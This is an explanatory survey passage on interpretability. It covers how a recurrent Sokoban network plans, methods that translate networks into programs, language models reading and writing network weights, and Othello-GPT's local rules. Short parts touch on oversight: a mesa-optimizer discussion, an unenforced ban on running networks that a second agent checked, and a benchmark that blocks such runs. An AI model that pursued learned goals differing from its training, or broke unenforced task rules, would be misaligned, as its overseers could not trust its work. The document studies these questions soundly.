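gate = φ(K₁ ∗ observation + K₂ ∗ h from the layer below + K₃ ∗ own previous h + b)

Each K is a set of kernels, the small grids of weights that a convolutional layer applies at every square, and ∗ stands for this operation. K₂ and K₃ cover 3 by 3 squares, so information moves one square at a time. For the bottom layer, the "layer below" is the top layer at the previous tick.

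The four gates i, j, f and o then update the two states:

c = f · previous c + i · j
h = o · tanh(c)

Taufeeque and colleagues simplified this by ablation. Replacing f with its average lowered performance by only 2.7%, and doing the same to the cell state carried over from the previous move lowered it by 21.3%. The same treatment of i, j, o or h left the network unable to solve any level. For most purposes, then,

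h ≈ o · tanh(μ + i · j)

where μ is a constant. Most of what the network retains from one tick to the next must pass through the kernels K₂ and K₃, and these contain the rules for updating the plan.

#### Starting and extending

The observation first passes through two linear layers. Consecutive linear layers are equivalent to a single one, so the researchers could merge them with K₁ into 9 by 9 kernels that map the pixels directly to the gates. In the merged kernels for box movement, a box activates squares ahead of it in the channel's direction, and a target activates the squares leading up to it. For "right", these are the squares to the right of a box and to the left of a target. The plan therefore starts as fragments at both the boxes and the targets.

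Other kernels extend the fragments. Along one row, with r(x) for the value of the "right" channel at position x, their combined effect is roughly

new r(x) = a · r(x − 1) + b · r(x + 1)

The first term copies the plan one square to the right, which extends a path forward from a box. The second copies it one square to the left, which extends a path backward from a target. Taufeeque and colleagues call these linear plan extension kernels.

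Turn kernels connect different directions. A box that arrives on a square moving right could leave it moving down, so activity in the "right" channel also adds a little to the "down" channel at the appropriate square. Turn weights are smaller than straight-line weights, so a path continues straight until something stops it, and turns become important only then.

These kernels contain some of the rules of Sokoban. When the player pushes a box right, the box moves one square to the right, and the kernel for "right" shifts activity by the same distance. In planning research, a rule for which position follows from which action is called a transition model, and the first version of the paper uses this term for the extension kernels.

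#### Stopping

On their own, the extension kernels would continue a path through walls and past its target. In one example, the "right" plan extended onto the squares of the box and the target, but the observation and the channels that mark targets added negative values there, which cancelled the extension. Walls stop a path in the same way.

### Two equally good paths

A simple level shows these rules working together. It has one box and a target below it and to the right, so the player can push the box down and then right, or right and then down. Both routes are equally long. Counting ticks from the start of the level, Taufeeque and colleagues describe the following sequence:

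1. At the second tick, the observation kernels have already made parts of both routes visible. On the box's own square, "down" and "right" have similar values.
2. From the second tick to the eighth, the extension kernels lengthen the fragments and carry them round the corners. The negative values at the target and at obstacles stop them from going too far.
3. At the sixth tick, which is the last one before the network's second move, "down" wins on the box's square. The other route fades as the suppression continues.

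The decision comes from the weights between the short-term channels. Each direction reinforces itself and suppresses the other directions on the same square. Averaged over the kernels, the reinforcing weights have a magnitude of about 0.5 and the suppressing weights about 0.2. The self-reinforcing weight for "down" is somewhat larger than the one for "right", which breaks the tie.

A calculation shows how a small advantage becomes decisive. Suppose that both directions start at 1 and that "down" reinforces itself with a weight of 0.55 instead of 0.5:

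new down = 0.55 · down − 0.2 · right
new right = 0.5 · right − 0.2 · down

| Update | Down | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.03 | below 0 |

Both values shrink because the example leaves out the channels' other inputs. After three updates, "down" is about four times as strong as "right", and after the fourth, "right" is negative.

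The researchers tested this on a level they designed for the purpose. When they set the kernels between the "down" and "right" channels to zero, both routes stayed active, so the kernels are necessary for the choice in that level.

Long-term channels are not part of the competition. If they were, a plan for the first box to go right would erase the plan for a later box to go down from the same square.

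### Backing out of a dead end

The straight route is sometimes wrong. In a 20-by-20 level the researchers built, a path growing backward from the target comes to a fork. It can continue upwards, along squares from which a box would move down, or turn left, along squares from which a box would move right. The kernels for straight lines are stronger, so the path goes up. It reaches a wall, turns into the "right" channel and then runs into another wall.

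The second wall adds a strong negative value at the end of the path. The extension kernels multiply their input, so they pass on negative values the same way as positive ones. This path had grown backward from the target, and the forward kernels carry the negative value back along it to the fork, where it weakens the upward route until the alternative takes over. The new path then meets the one growing from the box, which completes the plan.

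When the researchers made the values at the wall positive, the network planned a path straight through the wall instead of abandoning the dead end. The proposed rule predicts this specific mistake.

### From the plan to the next move

To push a box down, the player must stand above it. One kernel therefore copies the box's "down" plan, shifted one square up, into a "down" channel for the player. The player's channels have their own extension kernels, which find a path from the player to the box.

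Four other channels then extract the part of the plan on the player's square. The network spreads their highest value over the whole grid, and a small final network determines the move from it. After the move, the observation kernels respond to the new positions of the player and the box by adding values of the opposite sign to the plan, which deletes the step just taken.

### How well the account holds up

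The researchers first tested whether the path channels hold the plan. They replaced the values in a group of channels with those the channels would have if the network had started from a blank state one observation earlier. This removes what the channels had built up over many moves but keeps their recent computations. On medium-difficulty levels, replacing the values in the 59 path channels lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, while doing so in the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. To control for group size, they repeated the test on 37 randomly chosen path channels, and the solve rate still fell by 41.3%.

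They then edited the channels in 10,000 situations from ordinary levels to make the network take a different move. For the plan channels, an attempt counted as successful if any alternative direction worked.

| What the researchers edited | Success |
|---|---|
| Pooled next-move channels | 99.7% |
| Local next-move channels | 98.9% |
| Box- and player-movement channels | 88.1% |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
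| Player-movement channels | 53.2% |
| Box probe from the 2024 study | 82.5% |
| Player probe from the 2024 study | 20.7% |

Taufeeque and colleagues say their channels work better than the probes. The improvement is large for the player's movements but less than four percentage points for boxes, where each figure has a margin of error of more than two points. The player channels also score lower than they might because the test included situations in which the player was pushing a box, when these channels have no effect.

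#### A level sixteen times larger

A good rule should also explain the network's failures. The network solves the dead-end level at 20 by 20 squares but fails at 30 by 30 and 40 by 40. The activations show that it fails because the plan gets weaker with every square and dies out after 10 to 15, which was far enough for the small levels used in training. To run the network on anything other than a 10 by 10 grid, the researchers had to replace its final part with a probe of 135 weights, which agrees with the original on 77.9% of moves.

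If the extension kernels cause this decay, stronger kernels should carry the plan further. The researchers multiplied K₂ and K₃ by 1.2, and the network then solved the 40 by 40 level. On a second type of level, with a long zigzag path, the largest size it could solve rose from 15 by 15 squares to 25 by 25. Scaling all the weights, or only the kernels of the path channels, worked less well.

The 20% makes such a difference because its effect compounds with each square. If each step kept 80% of a plan's strength, 3.5% would be left after 15 squares. Multiplying each step by 1.2 would keep 96%, leaving 54% after the same distance. A factor of 1.4 would make the plan grow by 12% per square, to more than five times its original strength. This growth might be why larger factors make the real network erratic, with its plan getting stuck on wrong routes. The paper is inconsistent about the factor.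 The main text of the later version reports success on the 40 by 40 level with 1.4, but the appendix gives 1.2 and shows the network getting stuck at 1.4.

#### Five networks and many untidy kernels

The researchers also trained four more networks from different random starting weights. In each, an automatic method found 28 to 36 channels for planned moves, including short-term and long-term ones. All four networks had extension kernels, and most had the pattern of reinforcement and suppression. In the original network, this pattern appeared after 19 million training steps, less than 1% of the total.

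The replication makes it unlikely that the procedure was an accident of one training run. But all five networks share a design in which information moves from square to square, which favours rules of this kind. The automatic labels are also rough, giving the original network 31 box channels compared with 20 in the labelling by hand.

A more serious weakness is that the neat patterns are averages over many kernels. The appendix shows the individual kernels connecting the "down" channels for boxes, and most lack the ideal pattern. The extension rule may describe what the kernels do together, but nobody has shown that it describes each one.

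### What the weights add to a causal map

Patching could have shown that the "right" channel on one square affects the same channel on the next square. The weights also give the sign and size of that effect, and they are the same on every square of every level, so researchers can predict what happens on untested boards. Taufeeque and colleagues contrast this with explanations of language models that hold only for the prompt under study.

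The weights can also distinguish two rules that look alike in ordinary play. One rule extends a path only into free squares, while the other extends it everywhere and then subtracts something at obstacles. Both produce the same plan if the subtraction is large enough, so a map with arrows from the path and from the wall fits either rule. The kernels show that the network adds the two influences, which is the second rule. The difference matters when a path is unusually strong, because it could then outweigh the negative value of a wall.

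Reading the weights helps mainly with two of the five gaps that causal maps leave, the missing rules and untested positions. The meaning of each channel still came from watching activations and testing the labels. A kernel's effect in a given position also depends on the gates, which multiply each other, so it can't be determined from the kernel's weights alone. Rules for labelled channels reveal little about unlabelled ones.

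The 21 unlabelled channels are the largest remaining gap. An appendix table describes them as not very useful, but the main text says they are sometimes important and seem to matter in harder levels. They and the other non-path channels together account for the small but not negligible 10.5% drop in the ablation.

Some behaviour is also still unexplained. The network sometimes pushes one box partway, turns to another and then comes back. This can save steps, but the researchers don't know what triggers the switch. Paths tend to grow towards boxes and targets rather than in every direction, but only over up to 10 or 15 squares. Moving the player one square, or slightly changing an obstacle, can make the network choose another plan for no apparent reason.

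### Is it search?

The weights narrow the disagreement between the two probe studies. Fragments of all the candidate routes lie on the same grids and compete square by square, and the weights show no sign of a procedure that completes plans one at a time, scores each and compares the scores. This would explain why the 2024 study found no separate value for each plan. It also supports Bush and colleagues' account, based on their probes, of paths growing from both ends.

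It is less clear whether the competition involves an evaluation. The first version of the path-channel paper says that the activations of the path channels are analogous to a value function, which in reinforcement learning estimates how much reward will follow from a position. The paper bases this on the size of the activations, which determines which route survives and is influenced by walls and targets along the whole path.

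The comparison to a value function is loose. Training penalises every step, so a value function should rate longer routes lower, but Taufeeque and colleagues report that the path channels do not represent a plan's length. The network tends to choose shorter routes because they connect to the target first. A wave spreading through a maze from both ends would also find a short route, without estimating any reward. The network has a separate output trained to predict reward, which the researchers suspect simply counts the active squares in the path channels.

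The subtitle of the first version includes "a transition model and value function". The later title instead refers to path channels and plan extension kernels, terms that describe the parts of the network without comparing them to anything. Both versions describe the same mechanism, and an appendix to the later one still matches parts of the network to the components of a search algorithm, including a value function. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues use the looser phrase "sort of a value function" in *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, the slides for a conference talk.

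The researchers still make their largest claim, that the network is a mesa-optimizer. This term, from a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, refers to a trained system that itself optimises for a goal, which may differ from the one it was trained on. The slides define optimisation as considering many plans and picking the best by some criterion. The Sokoban network does hold several partial plans at once and keeps one of them. As far as the weights show, its criterion is mostly which route connects first and avoids the walls. Anyone who accepts this as a measure of the best plan can call the network an optimiser. The group's own 2024 study uses a stricter definition, under which a search has to evaluate the predicted outcomes of its plans, and the evidence that the network does this is still weak.

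## Translating a network into a program

Taufeeque and colleagues worked out the Sokoban network's rules by hand, and most of their findings are descriptions and formulas that can't be run. Other methods produce a program, which needs an exact rule for every variable, including the rules a causal map omits. Anyone can run the program on a new position to check whether it picks the same move as the network.

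### State machines from recurrent networks

Researchers have extracted finite-state machines from recurrent networks since the 1990s. A network's hidden state may never take the same value twice, but many nearby values can have the same effect on what the network does next. To build a machine, researchers run the network on many inputs, record its hidden states and group the similar ones. Each group becomes one of the machine's memory states, and the researchers record which group follows it for each input.

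Take a network that reads binary digits one by one and reports whether it has seen an odd number of 1s. If its hidden states fall into two groups, the whole machine fits in a small table:

| Memory state | After reading 0 | After reading 1 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | Even | Odd | 0 |
| Odd | Odd | Even | 1 |

Koul and colleagues built their state machines for Atari games this way, using extra units that can take only a few values to do the grouping. A long table can be accurate and still explain very little, as with the Pong machine, whose moves turned out not to depend on the screen.

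### MIPS: from hidden states to Python

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, added a step that turns a table into a formula. Their method, MIPS, automatically turns a recurrent network into a Python program. They tested it on 62 small tasks, none of them games, that involved lists of numbers, such as adding two binary numbers or keeping a running total.

#### Simplifying the network

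The networks have the same basic form as the recurrent players described earlier:

hᵢ = f(hᵢ₋₁, xᵢ)
yᵢ = g(hᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the current input, hᵢ is the hidden state, yᵢ is the output, and f and g are small feed-forward networks. Michaud and colleagues look for the smallest network that does the task without errors. They train five copies of each size from different random weights and accept a size if one copy gets all 65,536 test examples right. For 16 of the tasks, one hidden unit was enough.

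Even a tiny network can be hard to read, because the same behaviour can come from many sets of weights. A network that needs to remember two numbers p and q could store p + q and p − q instead, as long as the later weights undo the mixing. In general, if A is any invertible matrix and f is linear, with hᵢ = Whᵢ₋₁ + Vxᵢ + b, the network can store h′ = Ah instead and use the weights

W′ = AWA⁻¹, V′ = AV, b′ = Ab

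MIPS chooses A so that W′ has as few non-zero entries as possible. It then rounds every weight within 0.01 of a whole number.

The effect is easy to see on a network that adds up the last five inputs. Without the simplification, the extracted program has lines such as

next_d = −b + e − x + 472

In the second program, the lines read "next_b = a" and "next_c = b", so each variable holds one earlier input, and the output is a + b + c + d + e. Both programs describe the same network and give the same sums, but their variables mean different things. The network's behaviour doesn't favour either program, and researchers prefer the second because it is simpler.

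#### Turning activations into whole numbers

MIPS next records the hidden states and looks for a pattern in their positions. Sometimes they form 2, 4 or 8 tight clusters, which suggests that the network stores one, two or three bits. MIPS tries every way of labelling the clusters with bits and keeps the one that gives the shortest program.

In other cases, the hidden states lie on a regular grid and stand for whole numbers. Suppose a single hidden unit takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. The gaps between them are all multiples of 1.5, so

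h = 1.5k + 0.2, with k = 1, 2, 4 and 5

and the program can use k instead of h. With several hidden units, the grid may be stretched and tilted, and some of its points may never occur in training. MIPS uses a more general version of the same calculation to recover it.

#### Fitting the formulas

The functions f and g are now tables of whole numbers or bits. For tables of whole numbers, MIPS first tries a linear formula with rounded coefficients. If this fails, it searches through combinations of simple operations. For tables of bits, it can always write a formula that lists the rows with output 1. If the output depends only on the number of 1s among the inputs, MIPS also tries a formula based on their sum and keeps the shorter of the two.

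Binary addition shows the result. The hidden states form four clusters, which stand for an output digit and a carry. At each column, the network combines the carry with two new digits:

| Number of 1s among the three | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output digit | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| New carry | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The generated program contains the lines

next_a = b ^ c ^ d
next_b = b + c + d > 1

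where b is the old carry, c and d are the new digits, and ^ gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. These are the rules of the one-bit adder in the microprocessor that Jonas and Kording studied, though the network had learned only from examples. Michaud and colleagues also used a verification tool to prove that the program adds any two binary numbers correctly. The proof applies to the program. It would carry over to the network only if the two also agreed on inputs nobody has tried.

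#### Successes and failures

MIPS solved 32 of the 62 tasks, with a task counted as solved only if the solution was right on every test example. GPT-4 Turbo, the language model used for comparison, solved 30 from examples of inputs and outputs. MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 Turbo did not. Michaud and colleagues had already excluded tasks that their networks failed to learn perfectly, so MIPS's failures come from translating the networks into programs.

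Two problems commonly prevent a network from being translated into a program. In some networks, noise or non-linear behaviour blurs the grid of internal states, so a few cells of the table receive the wrong whole number and no simple formula fits the result. Other networks compute with continuously varying quantities, which don't form a grid. This happened in tasks where the network had to identify the number that had occurred most often so far.

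Game-playing networks are likely to have the second problem. In the Sokoban network, for example, rounding the activations to a few levels could remove the small difference that decides between two routes. MIPS also failed on some arithmetic that looks easy. It extracted a running total modulo 3 but failed for every modulus from 4 to 8, so it would not have extracted the remainder in the stone game in this test.

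Games also differ from these tasks because chess networks make mistakes, and a program that accurately describes such a network has to make the same ones. A network that adds binary numbers perfectly gives the same answers as any correct program for addition.

### A transformer built for translation

MIPS works on recurrent networks, but Leela and Othello-GPT are transformers, in which many features share the same activations. Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Weights to Code*, avoid this difficulty by changing the network before training. Their Discrete Transformer differs from an ordinary one in three ways:

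- It appends the result of each step to the residual stream as a new number instead of adding it to the values already there, so the earlier ones stay intact.
- An attention head can only copy one number from one position to another, whereas an ordinary head blends information from many positions.
- The sub-networks that do the arithmetic usually read just two numbers and output one.

Choosing a single number to copy is an all-or-nothing decision, and gradient descent needs gradual changes. Training therefore starts with soft choices and hardens them. In simplified form, without the random sampling used in training, an option with score s receives the share

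share = exp(s / τ) / sum of exp(s / τ) over all options

where τ is called the temperature. With two options that score 2 and 1, the first gets 52.5% at τ = 10 and 99.995% at τ = 0.1. Zhang and colleagues lower τ from 10 to 0.1 during training, so that the network ends up using one option almost exclusively.

They then translate each part separately. They test whether each attention head always copies from a fixed distance back, or always picks the largest or smallest number in a recent window. A search program looks for a formula that fits each arithmetic sub-network's recorded inputs and outputs. They assemble the program backwards from the output, replacing each number with the rule that produced it and dropping numbers with very small weights.

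One network learned to output 1 when exactly one of the last two binary digits is 1. Its extracted code contains several awkward constants. Multiplying everything out gives roughly

output = 0.99x + 0.99y − 2xy + 0.01

for the current digit x and the previous digit y. Zhang and colleagues simplify this to x + y − 2xy, which is exactly right for all four combinations of digits. Two of the network's heads copied the same previous digit, so the translation also shows some redundant work.

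The extracted programs were perfect on 20 of the 24 whole-number tasks that Zhang and colleagues report, one fewer than MIPS. They were wrong on about 1% of cases in binary addition, which MIPS solved, and on 98% in a simulation of a magnetic field. The method also produced accurate programs for five tasks with continuous quantities, such as a damped oscillation, to which MIPS doesn't apply. These figures somewhat overstate the method's success, because Zhang and colleagues left out tasks whose rules their formula search cannot express, such as recognising a palindrome.

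#### What the restriction costs

Since a head copies one number and a sub-network combines two, the network needs many layers to bring together information from many places. Zhang and colleagues accept that the required depth may grow with the length of the input, and their experiments used small networks on short tasks. Chess would be a demanding case because a move can depend on pieces all over the board.

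The more basic cost is that researchers must train a new network. They can't apply the method to Leela, and a Discrete Transformer trained on chess might play by a different algorithm. Zhang and colleagues demonstrate how strongly the design influences what a network learns. Normally, their network finds the larger of two numbers by arithmetic:

max(x, y) = y + ReLU(x − y)

When they removed the arithmetic sub-networks, it learned an attention head that copies the larger number directly. In a simulated spring, they hid the two previous outputs, and the network replaced its usual rule

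yₜ = yₜ₋₁ − yₜ₋₂ + xₜ

with one that reaches further back:

yₜ = −yₜ₋₃ + xₜ + xₜ₋₁

Substituting the first rule into itself gives the second, so the two always agree. This control is useful for getting a particular kind of program, but a program from a restricted network is therefore weak evidence about an ordinary network trained on the same task.

### A Breakout network written by a language model

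Large language models offer another way to obtain code, because they can read a list of weights and write a program. *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, a blog post from MIT (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, 2 November 2026), reported that OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra could identify what small networks were trained to do by reading their raw weights, and could also write the weights of new game-playing networks without training them.

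Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) repeated some of these experiments in three days and described the results in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, a working note from the Alan Turing Institute. To test writing weights, they used a miniature version of the Atari game Breakout, in which a paddle at the bottom of a 10 by 10 board bounces a ball towards a wall of bricks. The network has 600 inputs, two layers of 32 units and six outputs, for a total of 20,486 weights. Astra set them in a single reply, without running any code.

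Astra's networks scored 514, 550 and 307 in three attempts, in line with the 517 in the MIT post. A network of the same design scored 25 after 500 million steps of reinforcement learning, although Goworek and colleagues consider this baseline weak. Astra did equally well on two versions of Breakout that the researchers had invented, one mirrored and one upside down, so it was not copying a known network.

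#### Turning the weights back into code

One of Astra's Breakout networks has only 815 non-zero weights and uses 6 of the 32 units in its first layer. Goworek and colleagues asked each of two language models, Astra itself and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, to translate it into Python. Both models received the weights, the network's design, and the game's rules and source code. They could analyse the weights with Python, but their instructions forbade them to run the network or any of its layers, or to simulate the game. Nothing enforced this ban, but another AI agent later checked the work and found no violation.

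Astra took about four minutes and Opus 5.5 about six. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states in the test, and over 1,000 games they had the same average score of 502.9. They also agreed on how the network plays:

1. Two first-layer units track the direction of the ball.
2. The other four predict the column where it will land, including bounces off the walls.
3. The second layer moves the paddle towards that column.

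This is a more careful version of the Pong algorithm that steers towards the ball's arrival point. Neither model found any connection from the bricks to the move. Their account also matches the design Astra described when it wrote the network, so researchers could, unusually, compare a recovered algorithm with the intended one.

In another test, Goworek and colleagues told the two models nothing about the game, and both still produced programs that reproduced the network's outputs. The models also translated three weaker Breakout networks, which other language models had written and which scored 336, 14 and 1. The programs matched every move in the tested states, including the bad moves, so the models were not simply writing programs that play Breakout well.

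#### Why a trained network is harder

Astra's network is easy to translate because it began as a program. Language models seem to design a strategy first and then choose weights that carry it out. In the tests, models could write a good strategy as Python about one generation before they could write it as weights. Opus 5, released in July 2026, wrote a Breakout program that scored 580 but a network that scored 31.

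Results on a task without an obvious program support this explanation. When Goworek and colleagues asked Astra to write a network for recognising handwritten digits, its three attempts averaged 49.6% accuracy. Comparing each image with an average image for each digit gives 82.0%, and a trained network of the same design reached 96.7%.

The weights themselves look very different:

| Breakout network | Share of weights in use | Median magnitude | Largest magnitude |
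|---|---|---|---|
| Written by Astra | 4% | 10 | 1,000 |
| Written by Opus 5.5 | 6% | 30 | 108 |
| Trained by reinforcement learning | nearly all | 0.08 | below 9 |

In Astra's network, a reader can work out when each unit switches on by following the few connections into it. In the trained network, each unit adds up hundreds of small contributions, and a variable such as the landing column may be spread over many units. Nothing in training keeps unused connections at zero, either. Goworek and colleagues report no successful translation of a trained network.

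Their results are preliminary. Most come from one to five attempts, language models wrote most of the experimental code, and nobody has reviewed it independently. The evidence in the MIT post also varies in strength. Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, notes that some of its eight experiments cover thousands of trials, while others rest on three or four correct answers.

### Boards that cannot occur

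The programs for Astra's network match it even on impossible boards, such as those with pieces where the game would never put them. The network written by Opus 5.5 has an exact translation only for boards that can occur in a game. Goworek and colleagues trace the difference to the size of the weights. Astra's decision units have weights of 200 to 1,000 and always switch fully on or off, while the corresponding weights in the Opus 5.5 network are 3 or −3.

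A made-up unit shows why this matters. Suppose it detects a ball in some region of the board by computing

activation = tanh(w · (n − 0.5))

where n is the number of balls in the region, and tanh is a function that levels off at −1 and 1. Breakout has one ball, so n is always 0 or 1.

| Balls in the region | 0 | 1 | 2 (impossible) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation with w = 3 | −0.905 | 0.905 | 0.9998 |
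| Activation with w = 1,000 | −1 | 1 | 1 |

The rule "on if there is a ball in the region" describes the unit on every board if its weight is large. With the small weight, a second ball gives the unit a third value, which the program doesn't cover and which could change the decision of a later unit that compares this one with another. A program that turns the unit on for exactly one ball and a program that turns it on for at least one would both be right in every real game, but they would disagree if a second ball appeared in the region.

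The test of 49,189 states may well cover most of what can happen in play. Astra's network ignores the bricks, so its move depends only on the ball, the trail that marks the ball's previous position, and the paddle. If the trail is always within one square of the ball, there are at most 9,000 combinations (100 ball positions × 9 trail positions × 10 paddle positions). The match is therefore strong evidence about real games. Few other games allow such coverage, and in chess any set of test positions is a tiny sample.

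Impossible states matter when the program is used to explain the network's internal workings. Interventions can produce these states, and a program that is exact only on real boards may then predict incorrectly.

### Reading networks that came from training

Researchers have also given language models the weights of trained game networks, but for a much easier task than writing a program. The MIT researchers trained networks of 17,253 weights on four games, including Breakout and Pac-Man, and asked Astra to name each network's game from its weights. When Goworek and colleagues repeated this, Astra and Opus 5.5 each named the right game in all 12 attempts. They did no better than chance when the weights were shuffled, so their answers depended on the weights.

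Most of this information is in the first layer. Each input of these networks stands for one kind of object, such as the player or an obstacle, on one square. The prompt tells the language model which is which. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, computed a single number for every input:

strength = √(w₁² + w₂² + … + w₃₂²)

where w₁ to w₃₂ are the weights from that input to the 32 units of the first layer. Drawn on the board, these numbers show Breakout's paddle as a line along the bottom and Pac-Man's maze as a maze, and a person can often guess the game. The pattern arises because an input that is never active during training leaves its weights unchanged. The map therefore records where objects appeared, which is not the same as what the network does about them.

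Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three new games to see whether Astra could go further. They asked about each network three times.

| Game | What Astra recovered | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| An asteroid falls towards a spaceship that shoots at it | The goal on the bottom row, the moving hazards, and that "up" has no effect | That the spaceship fires the hazards |
| Whac-A-Mole, where the player hits a mole by doing nothing while standing on it | The nine holes, the dangerous moles and the name of the game | That doing nothing is how the player hits |
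| A shooter fixed to the middle row, where "up" and "down" fire | The layout; in one attempt, also that "up" and "down" fire | That missed shots wrap around the board |

The layouts were accurate in detail. An earlier, less trained Whac-A-Mole network used only six of the nine holes, and Astra identified those six. When the mechanics were unclear, Astra tended to substitute a familiar game. It called the asteroid game Frogger in all three attempts, though its description of the board was almost entirely right.

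Some of these omissions are due more to the question than to the reader. A network can learn to dodge bullets without representing who fired them, so that fact may not be in its weights. The Whac-A-Mole result is harder to excuse, because the trained network has to choose "do nothing" when it stands on a mole, and a correct translation of its weights would contain that rule.

*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) reports a similar mixture of accurate calculation and guesswork. Ahmed gave Opus 5.5 the weights of image classifiers, about 125,000 per network, and no tools. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, it correctly found that the outputs fall into two groups, vehicles and animals. When Ahmed rearranged the outputs, Opus 5.5 found the groups in their new places but still named the classes in CIFAR-10's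 usual order, so every pair of classes it interpreted was wrong. It also misidentified three networks trained on pictures of fast food as CIFAR-10 networks. Most of these results come from single attempts. According to Ahmed, the model's answers drew mainly on the first and last layers and only sampled the middle, where a game-playing network would do most of its computation.

*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tests such abilities under stricter conditions, with software that blocks or detects attempts to run the network. On ten reading tasks, GPT-6.1-sol scored 0.928 out of 1 and Opus 5.5 scored 0.744. These scores are lower bounds, because suspicious runs count as zero until someone reviews them. In the reading tasks the paper describes, a model has to identify what a network was trained on or find a particular component, so a high score does not mean the model could write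 out a trained network's algorithm.

### Networks with a known answer

Researchers can also use networks that start from a program to test whether a method recovers the right variables and rules, because they know the program. They can't do this with Leela or the Sokoban player.

Tracr, a compiler that David Lindner and colleagues published in 2023, takes a program in RASP, a small language for describing what transformers compute, and produces the weights of a transformer that runs it. This compilation is entirely mechanical, whereas a language model can start from the description of a game and choose its own strategy. Goworek and colleagues suggest that networks written by a language model could make the test cases more varied and realistic, since the language model can describe the purpose of every unit as it writes.

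Test cases of this kind are better for ruling out bad methods than for confirming good ones. A method that finds the wrong program in a network with 815 weights and six active first-layer units is unlikely to do better on Leela. But a method could pass by relying on sparse weights and units that are either on or off, which trained networks rarely have. Researchers could make the test harder, while still knowing the correct program, by mixing the hidden units of a compiled network with an invertible matrix, as in MIPS, wherever the layers are linear. The network would compute the same function with weights that look much more like those of a trained one.

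## Checking whether the recovered algorithm explains the moves

Researchers can't check an account of a chess or Othello network on every position, so they need tests that a wrong account would probably fail. It makes sense to run the cheapest ones first:

1. Does the account predict the network's moves in positions that played no part in finding it? It fails if the two agree only in familiar kinds of positions, or if the account plays correctly where the network makes a mistake.
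2. Does it predict the effect of new interventions? It fails if the network reacts differently, or if an arbitrary change of the same size has the same effect. The Sokoban account passed a test of this kind when stronger kernels let the network solve the 40 by 40 level.
3. Does it cover most of the network's behaviour? It fails if it holds only in positions that researchers selected, or if the moves hardly change when they remove every part the account relies on.
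4. Does it beat its strongest rival? If a different algorithm does equally well on the other tests, the evidence has not identified the algorithm, however close the match.

### Mistakes as evidence

In Othello, a player must place a disc so that a straight line of the opponent's discs lies between it and another of the player's own discs. The discs in between then change colour. On one account, Othello-GPT works out the state of the board, finds every legal move, and gives all of them the same probability. The network's top move is legal 99.99% of the time, which fits this account but also fits any other account that produces legal moves.

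The network's mistakes are more informative. Cao and colleagues measured the probability it gives to illegal moves over 1,000 games. This probability was small but grew during the games, reaching 7.1% at move 58, whereas the account predicts zero throughout. They also sorted the illegal moves by the rule broken. Some land on an occupied square, some capture nothing, and some would have been legal on the other player's turn. A better account would predict which of these errors the network makes and in which positions.

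The choice of test positions matters too. Vafa and colleagues, cited by Cao and colleagues, studied a version of Othello-GPT trained on championship games. It could predict a move after one opening and reject it after another that led to the same board. When the researchers replaced even a small share of its moves with other legal ones, most of its games became invalid. Tests on ordinary championship games would have made it look as if the network kept track of the board. The researchers did not find this problem in the version trained on random games.

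### A rival that ignores captures

The simplest rival to a full board calculation is a network that remembers who placed each disc and ignores all later changes of colour. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) estimates how accurate a linear probe could be with this information alone. It treats this accuracy as a floor and asks how much of the remaining gap the probe on the network's activations closes:

normalised score = (probe accuracy − floor) / (1 − floor)

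With the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", the floor is 80.3% and the probe reaches 98.6%, so the normalised score is 0.183 / 0.197, or 0.93. With "black", "white" and "empty", the floor is 76.2% and the probe reaches 74.5%, so the score is slightly below zero. A probe could reach about 75% accuracy on colours without any information about captures, so that accuracy is not evidence that the network partly represents the board.

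The result for "mine" and "yours" rules out this rival explanation, because such a probe could work only if the network computes captures. The result does not show how the network computes them.

### Many local rules

Researchers who took Othello-GPT apart in 2024 concluded that it probably works out the board with many independent rules, each covering a few squares. Their main example is a unit called L1N421, which is unit 421 in layer 1 (both counts start from 0). *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours* gives its rule roughly as follows:

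if the last move was A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as "theirs"

"Theirs" refers to the player who has just moved to A4, the opponent of the player whose turn it is now. The four squares lie in a line from the edge of the board to the centre, so a disc on A4 often captures the discs on the other three. An earlier unit suppresses L1N421 when B4 is still empty, using information that attention heads carry over from previous moves.

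This rule of thumb does not check who owns the discs on B4 and C4, or whether a disc at the far end completes the capture. The unit therefore sometimes marks squares wrongly, and the network needs more layers to arrive at the right board. The rule also applies only to these squares, whereas the rule of Othello is the same everywhere on the board.

Other observations fit this explanation. In the first few layers, a probe's estimate of a square's content often swings back and forth before it settles, as we would expect if many fallible rules each added a contribution. The researchers also found hundreds of units in the later layers that detect legal-move patterns, and these are local rules too.

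#### Why a compact algorithm remained possible

The 2024 researchers said they could not rule out that the network also learned a single compact algorithm, which could be spread over many units that look meaningless individually. They had shown that certain rules exist in the network, but not that those rules alone compute the board. They had not listed enough rules to rebuild the network from them, which would have revealed whether anything was missing. The case study of A4 likewise presents it as a hypothesis that the whole board works this way.

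The most obvious compact procedure is to replay the game, updating the board after each move. Othello-GPT can't do this for a long game, because each update depends on the previous one, and a game can have 60 moves while the network has only eight layers. But other compact procedures might need fewer sequential steps.

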